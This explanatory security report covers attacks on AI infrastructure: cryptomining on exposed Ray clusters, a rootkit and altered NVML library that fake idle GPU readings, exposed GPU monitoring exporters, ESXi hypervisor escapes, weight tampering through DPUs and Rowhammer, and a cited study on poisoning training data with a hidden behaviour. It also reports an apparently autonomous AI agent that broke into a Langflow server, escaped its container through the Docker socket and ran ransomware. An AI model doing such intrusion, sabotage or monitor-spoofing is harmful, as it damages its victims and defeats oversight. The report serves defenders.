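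The dispute creates a practical problem for operators. A vulnerability scanner can usually identify the version that fixes a flaw, but no version fixed this one, so a fully updated cluster could still be open to anyone. Lumelsky and Elbaz argue that operators therefore need software that monitors programs as they run. Oligo sells such software, but they are right that updating alone could leave a cluster exposed.

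Ray's developers added token authentication in version 2.52, released in November 2025. It rejects requests that do not include a secret shared with the cluster. The feature was off by default in that version, so updating did not protect an exposed cluster unless the operator also turned it on.

Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend firewall rules around the cluster, and a proxy that checks users' authorisation if the dashboard must be reachable from elsewhere. They also warn against making Ray listen on all of a machine's network addresses for convenience. An operator should instead choose the address of one internal network.

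### Stolen computing time in ShadowRay 2.0

Oligo found a second campaign in early November 2025 and called it ShadowRay 2.0. Its researchers think it may have begun in September 2024. According to CyberScoop, they believe a different group was responsible.

The attackers first sent harmless test jobs to many addresses and noted which clusters ran them. They then sent a job that measured each responding cluster's processors and GPUs, and used Ray's scheduler to start their software on every machine. Wiz points out that spreading this way required no further exploit. Infected clusters also scanned the internet for other open ones.

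One cluster had more than a thousand machines, and renting them would have cost over $3 million a year. GPUs were especially attractive to attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an NVIDIA A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so a hijacked server with eight of them is worth $576 to $768 a day.

Besides electricity or rent, the owner can lose computing time and running jobs. The attackers' software was set to take about 60% of a cluster's processors, apparently to avoid attention. A job that needs ten hours on the whole cluster would take 25 hours on the remaining 40%. Oligo also saw clusters where the processors were almost fully occupied. The attackers' scripts also stopped rival miners, and one rule selected any process that used more than a quarter of a processor, which a training job would easily do. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that criminal groups often ended legitimate work.

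The attackers mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but they also copied database passwords that gave full control of a company's production database. One server was connected to shared storage with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that attackers could have stolen proprietary models from the machines, but do not report that anyone did.

Removing the attackers' online accounts did not end the campaign. Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site where developers share code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub, a similar site. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours. Only the cluster owners could close the route the attackers used to get in.

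Those owners could learn little from Ray's dashboard. On one cluster it showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied. Lumelsky and Elbaz take this as a sign of a hidden miner, which the attackers had started in a way Ray did not track. The two figures alone do not prove it, since a model loaded but waiting for requests can produce the same readings. An operator could still have checked by running NVIDIA's monitoring program on the machine, but a year later another group made that check unreliable too.

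### REF3364: GPUs that appeared idle

In late October 2026, Elastic's security researchers observed a cryptomining operation run by a group they named REF3364. According to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026), the group entered through an exposed Ray job agent, the part of Ray that accepts jobs on a machine. The group's first jobs listed the machine's GPUs and sent the list to an outside server. The group then opened a remote command line and added its own login key so that it could return without using Ray.

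It is unclear how they then became root. A kernel flaw such as Copy Fail would have been enough, but there is no evidence that they used one.

With root access, the intruders installed several programs. The main one, SANSAR, received orders through the anonymity network Tor and controlled two miners, one for CPUs and one for GPUs. A separate backdoor looked up its server's address in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. A hosting company cannot take down this public record the way GitLab removed the ShadowRay account.

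Two other components hid the mining. One was a rootkit, malicious code running inside the host kernel, that hid selected processes, directories and network connections from administrators. The intruders gave it a name that suggests temperature management and added it to the files that Linux loads early in the boot process, so restarting the machine did not remove it.

The other component changed the GPU readings. Monitoring programs such as NVIDIA's nvidia-smi do not read the hardware directly. They ask a library called NVML, which gets the values from the driver. The intruders put a modified version between the programs and the real library. It removed the miner from the list of GPU processes and made these substitutions:

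| Reading | What the altered library reported |
|---|---|
| GPU use | 0% |
| Temperature | A random value from 36 to 46 °C |
| Power | A random value from 100 to 200 watts |

The random values are more convincing than constant ones because a real sensor's readings vary a little. An administrator who logged in to look for a miner would have seen GPUs that appeared cool and unused, and no suspicious process.

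Many monitoring tools depend on NVML, so the same false values may reach a company's central dashboards. Collecting the readings centrally does not make them more reliable if each host still produces its own.

### Measurements from outside the host

An intruder with root can falsify a host's readings and logs, so once an operator suspects an intrusion, normal readings and logs from that host are weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The operator needs measurements from equipment that the host does not control.

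Electric power is one such measurement. Suppose each GPU in an eight-GPU server draws 400 watts while mining, for a total of 3,200 watts. REF3364's altered library would report at most 1,600 watts for all eight. A meter in the rack's power strip would show at least 1,600 watts more than the library reported, even after subtracting the power used by the rest of the server. The server's baseboard management controller can often measure power too, but an intruder with root on the host may be able to attack it, so the external meter is safer.

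High power use is normal on a GPU server, so the operator also has to know what the machine should be doing. If the job schedule, stored elsewhere, shows no work for a server that is drawing full power, someone should investigate. A server that reports 0% GPU use while running a large training job has either a fault or a false sensor. REF3364's method would therefore work best on machines that are idle for long periods.

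Network equipment provides a second source of evidence. Traffic volume is not much help in detecting mining, which needs little data, and ShadowRay 2.0's miners used encrypted connections that looked like ordinary web traffic. Destinations are more useful, because most training servers need to contact only a few known addresses, and a firewall outside the host can block all others. Such a firewall would have interrupted REF3364's connections to Tor and probably its mining. It would have been less effective against ShadowRay 2.0's updates, because many developers' servers have a legitimate reason to contact GitLab and GitHub. Traffic volume is useful for detecting the theft of weights, because a 140-gigabyte transfer shows in a switch's counters even if the host's logs omit it.

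A data processing unit, which is a separate computer from the host, can monitor the host more closely. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) describes a service that runs on this unit and reads parts of the host's memory, without monitoring software on the host. The service lists new processes, reports remote command lines and their connections, and calculates fingerprints of running programs and loaded libraries, which could reveal a modified NVML library. These are NVIDIA's claims about its own product. The service is less independent than a power meter because it has to interpret memory that a rootkit can change.

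Logs are useful if they leave the host before an intruder can alter them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* describes another mining operation from 2026, in which the intruders stopped the logging services and edited login records. Their miner deleted its own file and kept running from memory, so a search of the disk found nothing. Group-IB, the security company that investigated, advises operators to send logs immediately to an outside system that protects them from changes. Such a system keeps the record of how the intruders got in, although anything the host sends after they gain root access may be false.

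These measurements are based on how the hiding methods work, and Elastic does not report testing them against REF3364. They can show that a host is compromised, but not that it is clean. After an intrusion like this one, the operator should reinstall the host from a trusted copy and replace every password and key it held. Deleting only the miner would leave the rootkit, the login key and the backdoor in place.

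### Lava's study of the DCGM Exporter

Large operators collect GPU readings automatically. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter runs on each host and publishes the readings on a web page, where a central monitoring system collects them. Michael Katchinskiy of the security company Lava noticed how much information these pages contain and wanted to know how many were open to the internet.

His team carried out four scans between March and May 2026. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that they found more than 2,000 servers with over 12,000 GPUs, belonging to nearly 300 organisations. Lava estimates the hardware is worth $100 million. The pages list a unique identifier for each GPU, so the same GPU need not be counted twice if it appears in several scans. None of the servers required a password or encrypted the data.

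The pages showed each GPU's exact model, temperature, power and memory use, how busy it was and any errors, but not weights or prompts. An attacker could use them to choose targets, such as expensive idle GPUs on which to mine cryptocurrency unnoticed. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that nearly 60% of the GPUs showed no use when Lava scanned them, though Lava warns that this snapshot does not represent the whole industry.

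The figures by country are less certain. Help Net Security gives 5,274 GPUs in the United States, 2,054 in Romania and 1,967 in China. The Vanguard USA, reporting on a later post by Lava, gives 4,724 for China, and neither outlet explains the difference. Lava cautions that an IP address does not prove where a machine is, because its traffic may pass through another country.

The team also looked at Prometheus Node Exporter, which reports on a server's operating system and other hardware. They found 12,096 exposed hosts with the fast network adapters common in AI clusters. Some revealed their kernel version, which would help an attacker decide whether to try exploiting a kernel flaw such as Dirty Frag.

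### How an attacker could stop the monitoring

About a quarter of the exposed DCGM Exporters also served debugging pages, which developers use to measure a program's performance. Some of these pages keep a request open for as long as the visitor chooses, and each open request takes memory. With enough requests at once, the exporter runs out of memory and crashes. The operator then cannot monitor the GPUs' health until the exporter restarts.

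Lava's researchers at first blamed the operators for leaving the debugging pages on. Then they ran NVIDIA's official container unchanged and found the same pages. The operators had exposed the exporter to the internet, but the debugging pages came from NVIDIA. The company accepted the report and published the flaw on 28 July 2026 as CVE-2026-47483, with a score of 8.2. Version 4.8.2 of the exporter fixes it.

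The score mostly reflects the loss of service, since OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists a high effect on availability and a low one on confidentiality. The entry recorded no exploitation on the day of publication. Losing the monitoring does not by itself stop a model. Training or serving slows down only if the exporter uses so much memory and processor time that other programs on the host run short.

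An operator can limit that effect by capping the memory and processor time available to the exporter's container. The kernel then stops the exporter when it reaches its memory limit, which protects the model's memory. The limit may make the exporter crash sooner under attack, but this is a good trade on a server whose revenue comes from the model. The monitoring system should also raise an alarm when a host's readings stop arriving, since either an attack or a fault could be the cause.

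The update fixes the crash but does not make the readings private. To keep them private, the operator has to let only the monitoring system connect to the exporter.

Responsibility for that setting is often unclear on rented servers. The largest group of exposed machines was at the GPU cloud provider Voltage Park, with 71 DCGM Exporters and 672 Node Exporters. The company confirmed that its customers had installed all of the DCGM Exporters and most of the Node Exporters, and it contacted those customers. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's technology chief, Yakir Kadkoda, says that providers add GPUs faster than they can secure them and that customers often don't know what they are exposing. Providers could reduce the problem by blocking internet access to these ports unless a customer asks for it.

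AMD's equivalent tool, the Device Metrics Exporter, had a more serious fault. It accepted connections on every network address and could let a remote attacker change the GPU's configuration, according to *CVE-2026-0481* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The vulnerability has a severity score of 9.2. An exporter only needs to read values, so a version that couldn't change settings would have limited the harm to disclosure.

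### Exposed, vulnerable and compromised machines

Reports on open AI servers often give one large number, which may count exposed, vulnerable or compromised machines. A machine is exposed if a stranger can reach it over the internet, vulnerable if the stranger could also misuse it, and compromised only once someone has done so.

The number of exposed Ray servers is easily confused with the number that are vulnerable or compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz give more than 200,000 exposed servers in one place and more than 230,000 in another. They confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised, and some of the rest were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Their growth figures are also inconsistent, because they describe "a few thousand" exposed servers at the time of the first campaign but also a tenfold increase, which would mean about 20,000 at the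 start.

Among other AI programs, Ollama, which people use to run language models on their own computers, has the largest count of exposed hosts. The security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys reported in January 2026 that they had found about 175,000 in 130 countries over 293 days. The number online on any one day was probably smaller. Ollama has no login by default, so anyone who can reach a host can usually run its models and use up the owner's computing time without exploiting a flaw, unless the owner has put a password-protected proxy in front of it.

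| Software and date | Exposed | Vulnerable | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, November 2025 | Over 200,000, including honeypots | A portion, no number | Some clusters, no total |
| DCGM Exporter, March to May 2026 | Over 2,000 | About a quarter, through the debugging pages | None reported |
| Ollama, January 2026 | About 175,000 over 293 days | No count, but probably most, since there is no login by default | No count |

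Counts of compromised machines are much smaller. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reports that the PoeLLM malware had infected more than 3,400 servers by October. Most ran AI tools such as Ollama or LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to several model providers. Even if all the infected servers were exposed Ollama hosts, they would make up under 2% of the exposed total. However, this count covers only one operation, and other intruders may have gone unnoticed.

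Attackers' figures are less reliable. In July 2026, researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin obtained pictures of the control panel for NadMesh, a network of infected machines that searches for exposed AI services. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) reports that the panel showed 17,700 installations in total but 95,700 in the past 24 hours. The panel also listed 16 active machines in one place and 12 in another. QiAnXin's sensors recorded attacks from about 139 different addresses a day.

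NadMesh's operator wants the cloud keys and Kubernetes credentials on a server more than the server itself. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), written for Microsoft, examines attacks on LiteLLM gateways that also combine mining with credential theft. Other criminals have used exposed AI software to install ransomware. An owner who finds only a miner should therefore assume that the intruder has also copied the keys and credentials.

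NadMesh directed only a small part of its attacks at the AI services at the top of its search list. More than half of the traffic QiAnXin observed targeted Docker and Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software. Closing Ray and Ollama to the internet is therefore not enough if the same GPU server has an open Docker interface, which can give a stranger control of every container on it.

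## Ransomware on the host: ENCFORGE and VMware ESXi

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported an attack with ENCFORGE, ransomware that targets model weights, vector indexes and training data, among other files. The attacker got from a container to the host through Docker's control socket, which the container should not have had access to. Ransomware groups also attack VMware ESXi, a hypervisor on which the owner can lose every virtual machine's disk in one break-in. Backups can undo much of this damage, but they protect finished weights better than unfinished training runs or recently edited data.

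### An unpatched Langflow server

Langflow is an open-source program for building applications around language models. Its servers often store keys for AI services, cloud accounts and databases. Before version 1.3.0, the part of Langflow that checks users' code did not require a login, so anyone who could reach it could run Python code on the server. The Hacker News reports that this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has a severity score of 9.8 and that CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025. The server Sysdig described was still vulnerable more than a year later.

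Sysdig attributes two attacks through this server to an operator it calls JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026) argues in *JADEPUFFER* that an AI agent carried out the first attack on its own, based partly on how the attacker diagnosed and corrected a failed login within 31 seconds. The agent used the Langflow server to attack a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. It never saved the encryption key, so paying a ransom could not have recovered the records.

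After Sysdig published that account in early July, the operator returned to the same Langflow server with ENCFORGE. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent collected passwords and keys, tried them on internal databases and then found the Docker socket. Its first attempt to download ENCFORGE into the container failed. Over the next 5 minutes and 24 seconds, it wrote and corrected six scripts. The last one used Docker to copy ENCFORGE to the host, run a trial scan and start the encryption.

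### Why the Docker socket amounts to control of the host

An attacker who used the first NVIDIA toolkit flaw, CVE-2024-0132, also took control of the host through a container runtime's socket. In this attack, the socket was already inside the container. Docker's main program has root privileges and, in a normal installation, creates any container requested through the socket, including one with the host's entire file system mounted inside it. The first container's restrictions do not apply to the new one, so the attacker can use it to read or change any file on the host.

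This attack did not need a flaw in Docker or the kernel. Operators sometimes mount the socket into a container so that a monitoring program can list running containers or a build system can start new ones. Anyone who breaks into that container gains the same power. As with the toolkit flaw, a read-only mount does not prevent this.

Clark notes that Langflow does not need the socket. For tools that do, he recommends a proxy that forwards only specific requests, so that a monitoring program, for example, could list containers but not create them.

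### What ENCFORGE encrypts

ENCFORGE has a built-in list of about 180 file extensions, and Clark names 22 AI and data formats among them. They include Safetensors and GGUF files, which hold model weights, as well as PyTorch and TensorFlow checkpoints. The list also covers FAISS vector indexes, which applications use to search documents by meaning, and common formats for training data. An attacker can add other file types, and the program's help text suggests adding LoRA adapters, small files that adjust a larger model to a particular task.

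Clark concludes that the developer designed ENCFORGE for AI systems instead of adapting a general ransomware program. The help text supports this because it mentions LoRA adapters, which an ordinary criminal tool would be unlikely to include. But the list also includes Apple office documents and password stores, and the code contains instructions for closing Outlook and Word on Windows. ENCFORGE could therefore damage a company that has no models.

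The program encrypts only parts of each file, which makes the file unusable and saves time on very large weight files. It uses a new key for each run and encrypts that key with a public key stored in the program. Only the operator's private key can decrypt it, so a victim who pays could in principle recover the files. There are no reports of anyone paying or recovering files. In the ransom note, the operator threatens to delete the private key if the victim does not make contact within seven days.

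ENCFORGE has no function for copying data off the host. Clark's team found no network code in the program, no website for publishing stolen files, and no evidence that the agent had stolen any during the session. Many ransomware groups copy data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it, which puts pressure even on victims with good backups. ENCFORGE alone doesn't make that threat possible, but an intruder with root on the host could still copy the weights with ordinary tools, and this one had already collected credentials.

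### One observed session and an unnamed victim

The evidence for ENCFORGE comes from a single session. The Hacker News notes that Sysdig did not name the organisation or report any other use of the program. The agent's last script counted the encrypted files, but Sysdig did not publish the count. This evidence shows that the agent tried to encrypt the host, but not how many models or datasets it damaged, if any.

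Clark also does not explain how ENCFORGE got into the container after the download failed, although the final script copies it from there to the host. Sysdig obtained its own copy from the attacker's server.

The Langflow server may have been a decoy. In the first report, Clark describes the agent reacting to "planted" text and saving a file "inside the jail". Both phrases suggest that researchers had set a trap, but he does not confirm this. If the server was a decoy, perhaps no company lost a model to ENCFORGE. A label in the agent's commands suggests that the operator was tracking several targets, but Sysdig disclosed no others.

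### Settings and patches that would have stopped the attack

Several ordinary measures would have interrupted the attack on the Langflow server.

| Weak point | Setting or patch | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers could reach Langflow from the internet | A firewall, or a proxy that requires a login | Blocks the entry |
| CVE-2025-3248 | Langflow 1.3.0 or later | Blocks the entry |
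| The container had the Docker socket | Remove the socket, or put a restrictive proxy in front of it | Keeps the agent in the container unless it finds another escape |
| Langflow's process could write to the socket | Run Langflow as an ordinary user without access to the socket | Also keeps the agent in the container |
| The server could download files from the attacker | An outbound firewall with a short list of permitted addresses | Blocks the download, though the agent could try sending the program in through Langflow |

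Langflow 1.3.0 would have stopped this attack but is no longer safe. The Hacker News recommends version 1.9.1 or a later supported release, because CISA has since added two newer flaws in Langflow to its catalogue. Operators should also replace every key that a vulnerable Langflow server could read, since updating does not cancel stolen keys.

Two of Clark's other recommendations would probably have helped less. One is to stop Linux from running programs stored in directories Langflow can write to. The agent's Python scripts ran through Langflow itself, and ENCFORGE was meant to run from a directory on the host, so this restriction would not have applied to either. The other is to deny Langflow's process access to the model files. This protects the weights from an intruder inside the container, but an intruder with root on the host can override it.

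### One ESXi host holds every guest's disk

ESXi runs directly on a server, so the host and the hypervisor are one system. It stores each guest's virtual disk in a few large files. An attacker who controls ESXi can shut down the guests and encrypt these files without logging in to any guest. Security software inside a guest cannot stop this because the guest is no longer running. Disk encryption inside the guest keeps the contents secret but does not prevent this damage, since the attacker can encrypt the files again.

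Suppose a company runs its model server, its vector database and the storage for its training data as three virtual machines on one ESXi host. An attacker on the host can access each machine as a set of files, so ransomware can make all three unusable without a list of AI file formats to target.

Attackers can take over ESXi without escaping from a virtual machine. Many companies connect their hosts to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts, so that administrators can use their normal logins. In CVE-2024-37085, a connected host gave full administrator rights to any directory group named "ESX Admins". The host checked only the group's name, so an intruder with permission to create groups in the directory could create one with that name, even after the company had connected its hosts, and become administrator of all of them.

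Microsoft reported in July 2024 that several ransomware groups were using this weakness. VMware had given it a severity score of only 6.8, because the attacker first needs considerable rights in the directory. Ransomware groups often obtain such rights before they attack the hypervisors, so the score is a weak reason to postpone the fix. ESXi 8.0 Update 3 corrects the default. On older versions, operators can change the settings that grant the directory group its rights. They can also keep hypervisors out of the company directory, so that a stolen staff account does not give access to the hosts.

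### Hypervisor escapes in real attacks

On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, fixed three ESXi flaws that attackers were already using. By contrast, there are no confirmed attacks with Januscape or PwnEscape, the escapes that researchers demonstrated on Linux hosts.

The ESXi flaws affect VMX, a process that runs on the host for each guest and handles some of the guest's devices. A sandbox limits what VMX can do to the host. CVE-2025-22226 (CVSS 7.1) leaks memory from VMX, which helps an attacker find where in memory to attack. CVE-2025-22224 (CVSS 9.3) lets the attacker run code in VMX, and CVE-2025-22225 (CVSS 8.2) lets that code escape the sandbox into the host's kernel. An administrator of one guest can combine the three to take over the host.

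In December 2025, the security company Huntress saw intruders use an ESXi escape tool. Huntress' *The Great VM Escape* concludes with high confidence that they entered through a SonicWall VPN, a gateway for remote staff. They then used a stolen administrator account to reach the victim's main directory server, which was a virtual machine, and ran the escape tool there. They also began collecting files to steal. Huntress stopped the intrusion before any encryption took place and thinks it could have ended in ransomware.

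The tool supported 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1 to 8.0. Based on the tool's behavior, Huntress has only moderate confidence that it used the three flaws from March 2025. A file path in one component contains a date in November 2023, which suggests that the developers were working on the escape more than a year before Broadcom disclosed the flaws, when no patch existed.

The tool installs a backdoor that accepts commands from any guest on the host over VMware's internal connection between guests and the hypervisor. This traffic never crosses the physical network, so firewalls and network monitoring cannot detect it. Huntress recommends checking for unusual processes on the ESXi host itself.

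CISA confirmed in early February 2026, 11 months after the patch, that ransomware groups had exploited CVE-2025-22225. According to Help Net Security's *CISA confirms exploitation of VMware ESXi flaw by ransomware attackers*, the agency updated its catalogue entry for the flaw. CISA does not name the groups or their victims in such entries.

Spies have probably used these escapes too. IMDA's *Espionage campaign delivers VSOCKpuppet malware to Telco in Southeast Asia* (2026), an advisory from Singapore's media and communications regulator, describes a February 2026 attack on a telecommunications provider. The intruders broke into a web server in a virtual machine, then probably used the same three flaws to install a backdoor on the ESXi host.

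None of these ESXi reports names an AI service among the victims, and Sysdig does not name the owner of the Langflow server. The danger to models on ESXi is therefore inferred from how the hypervisor stores virtual machines. The inference is strong because the attack works the same way whatever the machines contain.

Prompt patching would have closed the three ESXi flaws before CISA's warning, but it cannot stop attacks that begin before a patch exists. A more recent case involves vCenter, which administrators use to manage many ESXi hosts at once. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a vCenter flaw since at least early September 2026, more than two months before Broadcom released a fix. Until a fix is available, an operator can reduce the risk by allowing connections to vCenter only from a separate management network.

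### Restoring weights, training runs and data

An organisation can restore encrypted models if it has a clean copy. Clark writes that it cannot restore them, but he also recommends keeping offline snapshots, which would provide that copy. Finished weights are among the easiest things to restore because they do not change after release. The owner can confirm that a backup is the same model by comparing its fingerprint, a short value calculated from the file's entire contents, with the original's fingerprint, stored away from the host.

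An unfinished training run changes constantly, so it can resume only from the last checkpoint that the attacker could not reach. For data that people are still editing, a weekly backup restores last week's version, and later edits can be recovered only from a separate history of changes. Without that history, people have to make the same editing decisions again. Owners can recalculate a vector index, but as Clark notes, they first have to restore the documents it describes.

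The copies also have to be out of the intruder's reach. ESXi usually keeps a guest's snapshots on the same storage as the guest's disk, so an attacker can encrypt both. If the host holds a password that allows backups to be deleted, an intruder with root can use it. It is safer for a separate backup system to fetch the files itself and keep them on storage that prevents changes for a fixed period.

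In SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload*, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, says companies must be able to recover more than model weights, including training and evaluation data, vector stores, model registries and the records that show where a model came from.

The following example uses assumed numbers. A company has an eight-GPU host with three things on it:

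- a finished model of 140 gigabytes, which the company copied to offline storage at release;
- a training run, from which it copies a checkpoint off the host every 24 hours;
- a dataset for its next model, whose labels four employees correct for six hours each working day, with a backup once a week.

Ransomware encrypts the host 210 hours into the company's current training run. The last checkpoint copy is 18 hours old. The data for the run is fixed, and the company has a separate copy of it, but the employees have worked for five days since the last dataset backup. A GPU costs $3 an hour and an employee costs $40 an hour.

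| On the host | Loss with these backups | Cost of repeating the work | Loss if all copies were on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | None; copying it back takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second | $0 | The whole model |
| Training run | 144 GPU-hours | $432 | 1,680 GPU-hours, or $5,040 |
| Label corrections | 120 hours of employees' work | $4,800 | All corrections ever made |

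The label corrections cost about 11 times as much to repeat as the GPU work, although they take up far less space. If the company saved a record of the changes outside the host every hour, it would lose at most four hours of employees' work, or $160. Copying a checkpoint every six hours would limit the training loss to 48 GPU-hours, or $144. These figures exclude downtime while the company rebuilds the host, which it has to do before restoring anything because the intruder had root.

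Clark estimates that rebuilding one fine-tuned production model costs $75,000 to $500,000, far more than the training run in the example. He does not publish the full calculation, but says that a single run is fairly cheap and most of the expense comes from repeated experiments and engineers' time. A company that loses its weights but still has the training code, settings and exact version of the data would not have to repeat those experiments, so its cost should be closer to that of one run. These small files therefore belong in the backup with the weights.

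## Altering weights and training data from the host

An intruder who controls a host can change a model so that the service keeps running but gives wrong answers, which can be harder to notice than ransomware that stops files from opening. The security company Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack on NVIDIA hardware in October 2026 by changing a model's weights in memory. Since 2025, researchers have also shown that an ordinary user of some NVIDIA GPUs can corrupt another user's model without first taking over the host. Intruders can also tamper with training data. A 2025 study found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights.

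### A changed model and a poisoned dataset

Changing a trained model's weights takes effect immediately. If the intruder changes only the copy in memory, the fault disappears when the serving software reloads the model from disk. Poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, perhaps months later. The fault is then in the finished weights and every backup of them. The owner has to find the bad data, remove it and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it.

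Operators often protect weights by checking the file's hash when the serving software loads it. If the hash matches the one recorded at release, the software copies the weights into main memory and then into GPU memory, where they may stay for weeks. An intruder who changes the copy in memory doesn't alter the file, so the file would still pass a second check. This gap between check and use lasts as long as the model stays loaded, much longer than the brief one in NVIDIA's container toolkit.

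### Two small computers with access to the server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, firmware and network connection, so administrators can use it even when the server is off. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. NVIDIA promotes its BlueField DPUs as a security layer isolated from the host, and builds them into every compute and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform. But that isolation makes it hard for security software on the host to notice an intruder on the DPU.

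Direct memory access (DMA) lets devices such as network cards read and write main memory without going through the server's processor. This speeds up transfers, but an attacker who controls a device can use DMA to read or change programs and data. Pen Test Partners, a security company, explains that attackers can do this remotely by installing malicious firmware on a network card. The main defence is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts each device to the memory the operating system has assigned to it.

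Both researchers and criminals have shown interest in BMCs. HD Moore's *LightsOut* (2026), a presentation on BMC security, lists 2019 work in which Nicolas Looss read a host's memory from its BMC. Cyber Security News (2026) describes CVE-2024-54085, which lets a remote attacker bypass the login on AMI's BMC software. CISA added the vulnerability to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025, and it was reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list. No report links those attacks to altered models.

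### Eclypsium's demonstration

Eclypsium gave its findings to CNN, whose story Scripps News republished. The researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on the tampered system told a user with chest pain to stay home instead of going to hospital. Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute and the user sees no sign of it.

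The attacker generally needs network access to the server's DPU or BMC. Certain security settings also have to be off, though CNN does not name them. NVIDIA replied that strong memory access protections can block the attack, which suggests that the IOMMU was one of those settings. The company also said it had found nothing new to the industry in the "hypothetical scenarios".

NVIDIA is right that DMA attacks are old. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, called these attacks "fundamentally the same" as others of their kind, and saw no reason to doubt the results. Changing a model's answers on one chosen subject is newer, but there is little public evidence about it. Eclypsium does not appear to have published a technical paper. CNN does not report which model the researchers used, how many weights they changed or how they chose them. It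 is also unclear whether the model's other answers stayed accurate, and whether they changed the weights in main memory or in the GPU's own memory.

Choosing which weights to change is probably the hardest step. An attacker could work out the change in advance on a publicly available model, but would first need a copy of a private one. Eclypsium also has a commercial interest in the subject, as its *Technical Blueprint* (2026) advertises a product that checks the firmware of AI servers against a database of known good versions.

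The company had already shown part of such an attack. In the conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov presented a way around secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. Secure boot is meant to allow only approved software to start. Lyakhov used the bypass to install malicious startup code on the DPU and then attacked the host's memory from there. It is not known whether the October demonstration used the same method.

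Operators can block this route by putting BMC and DPU management on a separate network that only administrators can reach, keeping the firmware of both up to date, and turning on the IOMMU. They also need to test that the IOMMU is working. OffSeq's *Technical Deep Dive* relays a finding that firmware from several major motherboard makers reported memory protection as active when it was not yet restricting devices during startup. A compromised DPU could use that interval because it is already installed when the server starts.

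### GPUHammer: one flipped bit in a shared GPU

An attacker may not need a BMC, a DPU or administrator rights to change a model. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row often enough, charge can leak from a neighbouring row and flip a bit there. Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

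*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show a Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000. The attack repeatedly accesses rows of memory to flip bits in nearby rows, and it produced eight flips across four memory banks, which are sections of a memory chip. The experiments tested four of the flips on five image-recognition models, with the attacker and victim taking turns on the same GPU. Two of the flips sharply reduced the accuracy of all five models. In the worst case, ResNet50 fell from 80.26% accuracy to 0.02%.

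One bit can do so much damage because of how a computer stores a weight. The models used a 16-bit format called FP16, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*. For ordinary values, the stored number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024).

The highest exponent bit is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311, which can distort everything the model calculates from it. The other two flips fell in the fraction and made almost no difference. The researchers found no comparable flip for models with 32-bit weights, though they searched only a small part of the memory.

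The attack also depended on a memory manager that immediately gives one program's freed memory to the next. This let the attacker place the victim's weights over a bit known to flip. The researchers moved the model and retried up to 50 times, which took about 30 minutes per model. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy its accuracy.

GPUHammer is closer to sabotage than to Eclypsium's selective change, because a model that gets nearly every answer wrong is easy to notice. Other researchers have aimed for more control. TechRepublic's *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* describes an attack that flips bits in a model's weights in a computer's main memory. The article's phrase "complete control" of the AI system is too strong, because the attacker needs access to the model and must run a program on the same physical machine.

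Error-correcting memory (ECC) stopped GPUHammer by storing extra bits that let the GPU repair any single flipped bit in a small block of data. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It also takes up about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

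### From bit flips to control of the host in 2026

Three attacks published in the first half of 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. These tables limit each program to its own part of GPU memory. If a bit flip changes an entry in the attacker's page table so that it points to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that second table and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

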